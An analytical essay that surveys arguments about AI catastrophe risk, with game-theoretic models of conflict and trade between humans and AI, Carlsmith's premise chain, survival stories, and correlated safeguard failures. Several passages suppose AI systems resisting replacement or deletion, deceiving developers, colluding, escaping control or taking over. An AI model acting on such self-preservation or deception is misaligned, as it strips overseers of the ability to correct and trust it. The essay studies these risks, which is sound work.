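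Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that this does not seem particularly hard. An operator might restrict a system's access to money and networks, record what it does, and cut it off when it exceeds its limits. But Kovarik and colleagues' extinction argument assumes that such restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people decide how much power a system gets in the first place.

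For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor give little attention to AI that improves its own design. A better design does not supply a factory, a licence or a customer's trust. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to the kind of self-improvement others fear. A year later, Rendall and colleagues wrote that its early stages were arguably visible in AI coding agents' work for AI developers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

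The claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, is weaker for systems that developers use in their own laboratories. Such a system may run code on the company's network long before any customer buys it, so slow-moving hospitals and cautious regulators would not hold it back.

The account also covers only a limited period. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what will follow the world they describe. They point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted computers. Because their thesis is partly advice, it could fail if people ignore it. Malpractice law gives doctors a strong reason not to let a chatbot make their decisions, but a hedge fund or an army might have the opposite incentive if delegating decisions made it faster than its rivals.

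### The replacement doctrine

Views like these belong to what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine. Its supporters generally share three expectations:

- AI will not cause human extinction or anything comparable.
- Separate sovereign states will continue to exist, because AI will not let one of them seize control of the rest.
- The economy will keep its basic structure, and people will still take part in it, if only as consumers.

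People who expect humans to coexist with advanced AI disagree about how soon it will arrive and how it will affect work. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, both prominent AI researchers, have said that human-level AI will take years or decades. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expect much faster progress, but both have written essays about a future in which AI does most jobs and today's political and economic order largely survives. LeCun thinks AI will change jobs and create new ones, whereas Altman expects the price of labour to fall towards zero. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has speculated that venture capital might be the only occupation left.

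The second and third expectations could come true without the first. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, whose argument Amadori and colleagues describe, warn of an "intelligence curse". The rulers of some oil-rich countries can fund their governments without a productive population, so they have less reason to provide schools or political freedoms. Automation could similarly reduce the need for workers in every industry, which could lead to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. States and markets would continue, but it would be a catastrophe if people permanently lost their influence over them.

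Amadori and colleagues group people by what they expect, not why. LeCun and Altman reach similar conclusions from nearly opposite beliefs about the speed of progress, and at most one of those beliefs can be right. The number of experts in the group is therefore weak evidence for its conclusion.

### Whether conflicting goals lead to destruction

Even if AI becomes powerful and wants things that people do not want it to have, this may not be enough for disaster, as Rory Svarc's comparison with nation-states suggests. Svarc also applies the comparison to instrumental convergence, arguing that a state can seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor, since it may care at least modestly about people in other countries.

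Cappelen and colleagues object that deterrence needs comparable power. They also think there is a serious risk that states themselves will cause an extinction-level catastrophe over the next few thousand years. Nuclear-armed states have avoided destroying one another for less than a century, so their record offers limited reassurance about a period that long.

How people treat AI systems could matter too. Cappelen and colleagues imagine conditions in which people constantly delete AI systems to make way for better ones, take everything they produce and frustrate most of their goals. An AI that wanted to survive would have more reason to fight under those conditions than under milder ones. To estimate the danger, they suggest asking how likely AI is to seek power, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely catastrophe is if both happen. The second depends on people, so Cappelen,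 Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* (2025), which prompted Svarc's critique, suggests creating conditions under which AI systems are happy to coexist with us.

Comparable power would not by itself make coexistence safe. The same paper describes millions of AI systems with roughly human-level intelligence running large parts of the economy and its weapons. People might well be able to hurt such systems, and so deter them, but a war with them could still destroy humanity.

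If AI became much stronger than people, coexistence would need a basis other than fear. One possible basis is Svarc's suggestion that a power-seeker may care modestly about others. An AI that valued human survival as much as a thousandth of all the resources it could use would leave people alone if that meant giving up less than a thousandth of them. An AI with access to the rest of the solar system might meet this condition easily, while one confined to Earth and short of land and energy might not. Nobody knows whether training would produce even this much concern, so the example shows only that peace might require much less than full alignment.

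Cappelen and colleagues also define survival more broadly than coexistence. They count humanity as surviving even if AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

### How legal rights could change the incentives

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, one of the philosophers behind the survival stories, look for a legal route to cooperation. They consider AI systems that can think strategically, have goals that at least partly conflict with ours, and have *moderate power*. Moderate power means roughly human-level abilities, within wide margins, so that a system has some chance of escaping control but would run a serious risk by fighting. People can switch off a weaker system, and law might have little effect on one strong enough to overpower humanity reliably.

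Under present law, AI systems are property. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would gain by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The first system therefore has a reason to resist replacement, and police, courts and governments would take the owner's side. Each side could expect retaliation after a limited attack, so Salib and Goldstein assume that whichever side attacks will try to disable the other permanently.

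They model the situation as a game with the payoffs below. Each pair lists the AI's payoff first and humanity's second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI gets more by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each by ignoring one another. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace in return.

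Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help much, because it already expects people to delete or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein next consider giving the AI a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make it work almost entirely for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. If this arrangement gave the AI a payoff of 1,500 and humans 3,500, the AI would do better to obey than to fight, and humans would do better to keep using it than to leave it alone.

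That peace is fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To obey, the AI would need more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans would need more than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AI. Together they would need more than 4,000, but only 3,999 is available. Every improvement for the AI comes at humanity's expense, so the AI has reason to doubt that people will honour the right for long.

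Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and a right to sue so that people could not force it into a bad deal by threatening to damage it.

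In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. Trade can continue after that, whereas an attack ends it, so both sides do better by continuing to trade.

Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, which weakens this result. If humans are going to attack, the AI still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. Trading is better only for a party that is confident enough that the other will trade too. If each side has to decide at the outset, and a long period of trade is worth 6,000 to each, the AI should trade only if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, a chance above 10% is enough. Contract rights would raise the value of peace, but each side would also need grounds to expect peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein think law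 can also help with this, by giving both sides an obvious set of shared expectations.

Salib and Goldstein leave out *discounting*, the lower value that an agent may place on later gains, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. An AI that makes 1,000 trades a year could meet this condition while discounting later gains by up to about 45% a year, but one that makes ten could discount them by only about 0.6%. The discount also has to include the chance that trade will end, perhaps because voters repeal the AI's rights.

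Salib and Goldstein find support for their argument in human history. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in earlier centuries have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. This is reasonable evidence that trade helps, although most of it concerns groups of people who could hurt one another and who all needed food. Trade has also failed to prevent some very large wars, including the First World War, which Britain and Germany entered as major trading partners.

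### Whether people would have anything to trade

The peace Salib and Goldstein describe lasts only while people have something that AI wants. An AI might at first buy land or minerals, but once it owned them, only human labour could give it a continuing reason to trade. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AI at some physical tasks for a while. After that, their argument relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

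Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 1,000 chip designs or make 100 repairs, while a person can produce one design or make five repairs. The AI gives up ten designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. If the AI trades the person two designs for each repair, both gain. The AI gives up two designs per repair instead of ten, and the person gets ten designs for an hour of repairs instead of the one they could have produced in that time.

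This shows that trade can benefit both sides, but not that people could live on what they earned. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, but their numbers fell sharply once their work no longer covered the cost of their keep. Similarly, the land that feeds a repair worker might be more productive to an AI as a solar farm, which could power robots to do the repairs. According to Amadori and colleagues, Amodei agrees that comparative advantage will keep people useful in the short term, but expects AI eventually to become so effective and cheap that this stops being true. In Lo and Zhao's model of AI populations, AI systems similarly stop helping people once the systems are good enough at restoring themselves.

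### Why rational parties might still fight

Goldstein (2025) is less hopeful about relations between people and AI when he considers how wars start. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the *bargaining model of war*, which James Fearon set out in 1995, to AI with broadly human abilities. In this model war is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides want. Both would do better to agree on roughly the division that a war would produce and avoid the destruction.

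Suppose that everything the AI and humans might fight over is worth 1, that the AI would win a war with probability 0.9, and that fighting would do damage worth 0.05 to the AI and 0.10 to humans.

- The AI can expect 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 from a war, so it will accept any share of at least 0.85.
- Humans can expect 0.1 − 0.10 = 0 from a war, so they will concede up to 1.00.

Any division that gives the AI between 0.85 and 1.00 is at least as good for both sides as war. The range is 0.15 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

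A deal exists, but it may not be one that people would like. If p is the AI's chance of winning and c is its cost of fighting, the AI will not accept less than p − c, so humans can keep at most 1 − p + c:

| AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of fighting | Most that humans can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

As the AI's chance of winning a war approaches 1 and its costs of fighting approach 0, the human share disappears. Long before that point, the share might be too small to feed everyone. These numbers reflect Cappelen and colleagues' reply to Svarc, since human deterrence is one of the things that make war costly for the AI.

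The formula also shows that a much weaker party can sometimes deter a stronger one. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources an AI wanted if the AI took over. In the third row of the table, if a dead hand raised the AI's cost from 0.01 to 0.20, humans could keep up to 0.21. But a dead hand would also be dangerous, because a false alarm could set it off, and the AI might find a way to disable it.

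Trade would help in a similar way. If peaceful trade increases the total from 1 to 1 + g, and war would end that trade, humans can keep up to 1 − p + c + g. Their bargaining power then comes from their chance of winning, the damage they could do, and the value of what they offer. If all three are close to zero, humans have to rely on the AI's goodwill.

Even when a good deal is available, the parties may fail to reach it. Goldstein thinks two causes of failure are especially likely between humans and AI.

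**Private information.** An AI's capabilities are hard to measure, its workings are hard to interpret, and it may analyse the same evidence differently from people. Suppose humans think the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.9 probability of winning, or weak, with a 0.5 probability. The costs of fighting are as before, so a strong AI will accept 0.85 and a weak one 0.45. If humans offer 0.85, they avoid war for certain and keep 0.15. If they offer 0.45, a weak AI accepts and they keep 0.55, but a strong AI fights and their expected payoff is zero. The low offer is worth 0.275 on average, so they should make it, even though it brings a 50% chance of war. If they knew which kind of AI they faced, they could offer what it would accept and avoid war.

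The AI could claim to be strong, but a weak AI would have every reason to claim the same. Proving its strength might mean revealing how it planned to win, which would let people prepare. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger between rival states, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles.

**Promises that nobody can rely on.** Suppose the AI has a 0.3 chance of winning a war against humans now, but will have a 0.9 chance in the next period. Each period is worth 1, and whoever wins a war now controls both periods. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 − 0.10 = 0.60 in each period, or 1.20 in total. If they wait, the AI might let them have everything in the first period, but they can keep at most 0.15 once it is strong. Waiting therefore gives them at most 1.15, so attacking now is better for them.

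Both sides would prefer an agreement that gave humans 0.65 in each period. Humans would get 1.30 in total, and the AI would get 0.70 instead of the 0.50 it could expect from war. But humans know the AI could demand more as soon as it became strong, so its promise to keep the agreement is not credible.

Small gains from trade could solve this particular problem. If trade adds g in each period, waiting is worth up to 1.15 + 2g to humans, which exceeds 1.20 when g is above 0.025. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is therefore compatible with Goldstein's warning about war. How much the proposal helps depends on the value of trade relative to the size and speed of the shift in power.

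Better ways of making commitments would help too. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries bind themselves to agreements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) includes the possibility that AI systems will use interpretability tools, which examine a system's inner workings, to make their commitments verifiable. This would probably help agreements between AI systems more than agreements between AI and people, because even if an AI could open itself to inspection, a government can't show what its successors will do.

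States at war can often stop at a river or a border that both sides recognise. The Debrief, a science news site, reports Goldstein's warning that AI might not respect geography or national boundaries. A system that runs in data centres on several continents has no obvious territory, so the two sides might find it harder to agree on who should have what.

### Worlds with many AI systems

The cases discussed so far have involved two sides, but many companies and countries could build powerful AI. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested that humanity might survive in such a world because aligned AI systems would restrain misaligned ones. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might be safer than a single dominant system.

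Suppose, for illustration, that each superintelligent AI has a 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 30% of them will be aligned. If all the systems bargain instead of fighting, and each gets an equal share of resources, the aligned ones will hold about 30% of the total and can use it to protect people. Most people would much prefer a guaranteed 30% of the world's resources to a 30% chance of having everything and a 70% chance of death.

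Cappelen and colleagues identify three ways in which this model could fail.

- **The systems might fight.** The private information and unreliable promises that lead to war between humans and AI could also lead to war between AI systems. Humanity could die as a side effect, or its allies could lose.
- **Destroying humanity might be easier than protecting it.** A single misaligned system might release an engineered virus that the aligned systems could not stop in time. Holding 30% of all resources would be little use against an attack that needed only a tiny fraction of them.
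- **Alignment might make systems weaker.** Developers may have to give up some capability to make a system safe. If each aligned system had half the bargaining power of a misaligned one, the aligned share would fall from 30% to about 18% (0.15/0.85).

The model also depends on some systems turning out aligned while others do not. If every developer uses similar methods, the systems may all succeed or all fail. There would then be a 30% chance that nearly all were aligned and a 70% chance that hardly any were, which is about the same odds as with a single system. Having more developers would improve safety only if their methods differed enough to fail independently.

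Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to tell whether one dominant AI system or many would be better for humanity. The answer depends heavily on whether attack or defence is easier. Many systems could check one another if defence is easier, but if attack is easier, each additional system is another that might destroy everyone.

### What would keep each future stable

Limited AI would be stable if the limits on AI's power held everywhere that could operate a dangerous system, since caution in a hospital would not make up for recklessness in an army. People who kept control of decisions would also have to avoid falling too far behind those who handed it to AI, or competition would gradually erode the limits. Regulation and liability could prevent this within a country, but preventing it between countries would require agreements or some natural disadvantage to delegating decisions.

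Coexistence would be stable if AI systems always had more to lose than to gain by taking what people have. Deterrence could achieve this for a time, but it would weaken as AI became stronger. Modest concern for people would last longer if it survived retraining and carried over to new systems. A lack of interest in the places and resources people need might also last longer. In either case, people would also have to leave the AI systems alone, even in the early years, when attacking them might look safer.

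Cooperation between people and AI systems would last only if people still had something valuable to offer, both sides obeyed the courts, and each trusted the other to keep trading. It would also depend on neither side knowing in advance when trade would end. If both knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack after it, and therefore a reason to attack before the other did. The same reasoning would apply to every earlier trade, back to the first. A widely believed forecast that human labour would be worthless by 2045 could therefore endanger the peace well before then.

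Measures that support one of these futures can undermine another. An AI that can earn money, buy computers and hire people has much of the power that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to withhold. Strict control of AI systems might preserve limited AI, but if the control failed, powerful systems could be left with little reason to trust people. Someone who gives limited AI a 40% chance under strict control, and cooperation a 30% chance under a system of AI rights, cannot add the two to get a 70% chance of one or the other, because each figure assumes a different policy.

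## How dividing the argument changes the probability

People who have no idea which future is likeliest sometimes give every future the same weight. The result then depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If the only options are coexistence, cooperation and conflict, conflict gets a third. Adding a future in which AI stays limited cuts that to a quarter. If someone then splits conflict into a war that AI wins, a war that humans win and a stalemate, conflict makes up three of the six futures and its weight rises to a half. Someone else might divide the weight equally between limited AI and powerful AI, then split the second half equally among coexistence, cooperation and conflict, which gives conflict a sixth. The probability of conflict ranges from a sixth to a half across these examples, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

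The rule behind these figures, which philosophers call the *principle of indifference*, is to treat all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because a die has six similar faces, but there is no obvious way to divide the future into similar possibilities.

How the argument is divided also affects people who do have views. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people's estimates lean towards an equal split across the categories they are given, which is called *partition dependence*. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

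### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Joe Carlsmith of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy made a well-known estimate by dividing the question into six premises that must all be true. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in 2021, gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
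| By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
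| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith described the numbers as subjective and unstable. He would have added a percentage point or two to cover power-seeking AI disasters that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10% in an updated abstract.

The estimate can double without a dramatic change of mind, because several modest increases in the individual probabilities multiply into a large one. If the first five probabilities rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, for example, the product would be about 10.4%. These figures are invented for illustration and are not Carlsmith's revised ones.

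The same sensitivity makes it hard to tell whether 5% is a cautious estimate. One reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% estimate means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the reader thought was far too confident.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They consider four survival stories:

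- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI emerges, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** Extremely powerful AI emerges and some systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

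They compare the situation to tossing up to four coins, each of which may be biased. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the second, and so on. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. With T, C, A and O for the success of the four stories in order, the probability of destruction is

P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

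"Destruction" here includes extinction, near-extinction, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The table shows how likely five imaginary people think each story is to succeed if the earlier ones fail.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
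| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **65.61%** | **21.6%** | **47.88%** |

The two methods start from different points, but both multiply the probabilities of things that all have to go wrong. Carlsmith's first two premises correspond roughly to both plateaus failing, his third and fourth to alignment failing, and his fifth to oversight failing.

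If one of Carlsmith's premises is false, humanity avoids one kind of catastrophe but might still suffer another, such as a disaster caused by misuse. By contrast, humanity survives AI by definition if one of Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories is true. Carlsmith's estimate also runs to 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years.

If someone's beliefs are consistent, every valid way of dividing the question gives the same probability. In practice, people may assign 50% to a vague question and also 50% to each of its parts, so the result depends on how the question is divided.

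### What "at least 5%" depends on

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". They reject the strong optimist's numbers because they see a serious obstacle to each story:

- Companies are putting a great deal of money and talent into making AI more capable, and AI may begin to improve itself, so a technical plateau looks doubtful.
- A lasting ban needs worldwide agreement, but every country has an incentive to keep developing AI.
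- AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist human control, which makes alignment harder. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, denies that this shows they would destroy us.
- Oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, because small yearly risks add up, but every method relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch.

Cappelen and colleagues suppose that the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, which leaves at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, alignment and oversight together must then have at least a 75% chance of saving us, which Cappelen and colleagues consider a strong commitment.

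Whether 75% sounds like a strong commitment depends on how the question is divided. If one story has a 50% chance of being true, and a second has a 50% chance if the first fails, the chance that one of them is true is 75% (1 − 0.5²). Similarly, two plateaus with a 55% chance each have a combined chance of about 80%. Someone could therefore reach the 5% threshold with four figures that all seem moderate.

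Slightly more optimistic estimates bring the risk well below the threshold. If each story has a 60% chance, the risk is 2.6%, and at 70% it is 0.8%. If the stories have equal chances, the risk is 5% or more only when each chance is about 53% or lower. Support for the 5% figure therefore has to come from the obstacles, since the formula provides no independent support. People who find the obstacles less serious can use the same formula to reach a much lower number.

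Two slips in the preprint also appear in the published paper. In one, Cappelen and colleagues imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance, and say the risk is roughly 24% to 81%. The correct range is about 32% to 81%, because there are four stories and 0.75⁴ is 0.316. The 24% figure would be correct for five stories (0.75⁵ = 0.237).

They also write that the strong optimist's probability of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. The correct ratio is about 2.9, since the optimist gives survival a 99.99% chance and the pessimist gives it 34.39%. The figure of 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's probability of destruction to the optimist's (0.6561 ÷ 0.0001). Neither this slip nor the earlier one affects the table, but this one makes the disagreement about survival look far larger than it is.

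### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose humanity has four safeguards that each work half the time. If they fail independently, all four fail with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If they always fail together, the probability is 50%, the same as with one safeguard.

Partial dependence can matter almost as much. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI systems learn to deceive their developers so well that every safeguard fails. Otherwise, each safeguard fails a third of the time, independently of the others. Each still works half the time overall (0.25 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.5), but the probability that all four fail is now 0.25 + 0.75 × (⅓)⁴, or about 26%. That is about four times what it would be if the safeguards were fully independent, and testing each one separately would not reveal the difference.

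Cappelen and colleagues' formula allows for dependence, because each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. If the four stories always failed together, the first would have a 50% chance of failing and the rest would be certain to fail after it. But estimating these probabilities requires imagining the earlier failures properly. Someone estimating the chance that oversight works must picture a world in which nobody stopped powerful AI and alignment has already failed, perhaps for reasons that also make AI harder to supervise. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems in conflict with people would be harder both to align and to control.

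Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for weaknesses shared by seven methods of making AI safe. They illustrate why this matters with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten will fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in one in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

They checked each method against seven conditions that might make it fail:

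1. Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the costs of safety.
2. AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
3. Systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
4. Systems collude with one another.
5. Training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
6. Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
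7. A system that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
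| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger one | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own to pursue | 1, with 2 unclear |

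The first three methods share nearly all their weaknesses, so using all three may offer little more protection than using one. Six of the seven methods could fail if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because this is the only weakness they share. The methods with the fewest weaknesses tend to be expensive or unproven. Dung and Mai suggest in their discussion that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which would raise its number of weaknesses from two to four.

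The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't yield a probability. Two methods that share a weakness could fail under the same condition, but they may not. The study also leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that people apply after training. It gives good reason to doubt that existing alignment methods fail independently, but it can't show whether the true risk is closer to the figure for independent failures or the figure for failures that always coincide.

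The philosopher Marco Grossi makes a similar point about the survival stories in *What are the odds?* (2025). He argues that the best way to supervise powerful AI may be to use other AI systems, which would work only if those systems were aligned. He starts with the moderate optimist, who gives every story a 50% chance, and divides oversight equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. Only the second kind can still work after alignment has failed, so he reduces the chance that oversight works to 25%. The risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.375% (0.5³ × 0.75), which is a 50% increase, although Grossi calls it roughly 33%.

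He then adds a third kind of oversight, which depends on a research ban. Each kind gets a third of the original 50%, or about 17%, and only one of the three can still work once alignment and the ban have failed. The risk becomes about 10.4%.

Grossi's assumptions are not quite consistent. He assumes that aligned AI would always provide successful oversight, so if alignment has a 50% chance, that kind of oversight should too, but his equal division gives it only 25%. His calculation also depends on the principle of indifference, which he acknowledges is controversial. The exact figures are therefore not very reliable, but his warning is still useful. People who give oversight a 50% chance while picturing help from aligned AI should lower their estimate once they suppose that alignment has failed.

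### Survival stories missing from the list

The list of survival stories may be incomplete, which would make the estimated risk too high. Dung gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems. Even if none were aligned or under human control, each might stop the others from taking over. People would not be supervising these systems in any ordinary sense, so someone estimating the chance of oversight might overlook this possibility.

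Broadening the definition of oversight to include such worlds does not solve the problem, because the person may still have overlooked them when choosing a number. Adding a fifth category called "everything else" does not help either because, in Dung's view, nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they have not thought of.

Dung concludes that the survival-story method gives an upper bound on the risk. Arguments such as Carlsmith's give a lower bound, because they leave out some routes to catastrophe. Dung recommends using both methods to find a range, and checking whether the lower bound exceeds the upper one, which would mean that at least one of the estimates is wrong.

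For example, someone might accept both Carlsmith's revised estimate, which puts the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, and a 50% chance for each survival story, which implies a risk of 6.25% over thousands of years. The risk over thousands of years can't be lower than the risk by 2070, because the longer period includes the shorter one. This person therefore has to revise at least one of the estimates, unless the estimates use different definitions of catastrophe.

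These are bounds only if the probabilities used to calculate them are right. The strong optimist's upper bound is 0.01%, but the true risk could be hundreds of times greater if 90% is far too high for each story. An incomplete list shifts the estimate in one direction, while errors in the listed probabilities can shift it either way.

In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree that the method gives an upper bound and are happy to add worlds with many AI systems as a fifth story. They see their categories as one useful way to divide up the future. But they doubt that missing stories make much difference. They compare the problem to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. The host can list the obvious reasons the friend might not come, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The friend could stay away for some other reason, but the host knows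 enough about parties to be fairly sure that the list covers most of the reasons.

The host's confidence comes from many past parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence, or fail to, so there is much less reason to trust a list of ways to survive it.

If unlisted stories have a 10% chance of saving humanity after the other four fail, the moderate optimist's 6.25% risk estimate falls to about 5.6%. A 50% chance lowers it to 3.1%, and only a chance above 84% brings it below 1%. Missing stories could easily halve the estimate, but treating the risk as negligible would require great confidence in possibilities nobody has described.

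Grossi thinks even this kind of adjustment can't give a reliable probability. He supposes that someone gives the catch-all category a 50% chance, which halves the risk to 3.125%, and then discovers that it contains four separate stories. If each of those gets a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. He argues that because nobody knows how many stories are missing, there is no sensible basis for giving the category a number or even a range. In his view, people can only give a probability of destruction that depends on an assumption about the missing stories.

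Grossi uses Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty to separate what the model can represent from what it can't. He calls uncertainty about unlisted possibilities *state-space uncertainty*, and uncertainty about the consequences of a choice *option uncertainty*. For instance, a serious accident might persuade governments to ban advanced AI research, and funding might disappear. If an AI system later became extremely powerful anyway, largely by improving itself, people would have only outdated methods for controlling it. The system might also conclude from the ban that humans were a threat. The attempt at a cultural plateau would then have made both alignment and oversight less likely to succeed.

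A careful user of the formula could partly allow for this by estimating how likely alignment and oversight are after a failed attempt at a ban, rather than how likely they are if nobody tries one. But the formula uses a single probability for both situations, so it can't show whether trying for a ban would reduce the risk overall.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky named a common fault in long chains of premises. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. If each stage has a 50% chance, the probability of passing all six is about 1.6%. Once Trump had passed the first four, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

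Yudkowsky identifies three errors that often occur together:

- **Ignoring what earlier stages would reveal.** A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances at the fifth should rise.
- **Treating optional stages as necessary.** There may be another way to reach the outcome.
- **Choosing middling probabilities.** People hesitate to say 90% or 95%, even when a step is very likely once the previous ones have happened.

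The third error can drive the probability of almost anything towards zero if the list is long enough. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that the market's confidence in Trump implied about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention, which might have sounded overconfident to many people. If someone underestimates each of six probabilities by just a tenth of its value, the product will be only 53% of what it should be.

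Silver's example doesn't prove that his initial estimate was unreasonable, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting probability might not have been crazy. Multiplying correct conditional probabilities always gives the correct answer, so the fault lies in how people choose the probabilities. Jeff Kaufman estimated the probability that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work, and Yudkowsky calls his estimate an especially bad case. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agrees that people can misuse the method.

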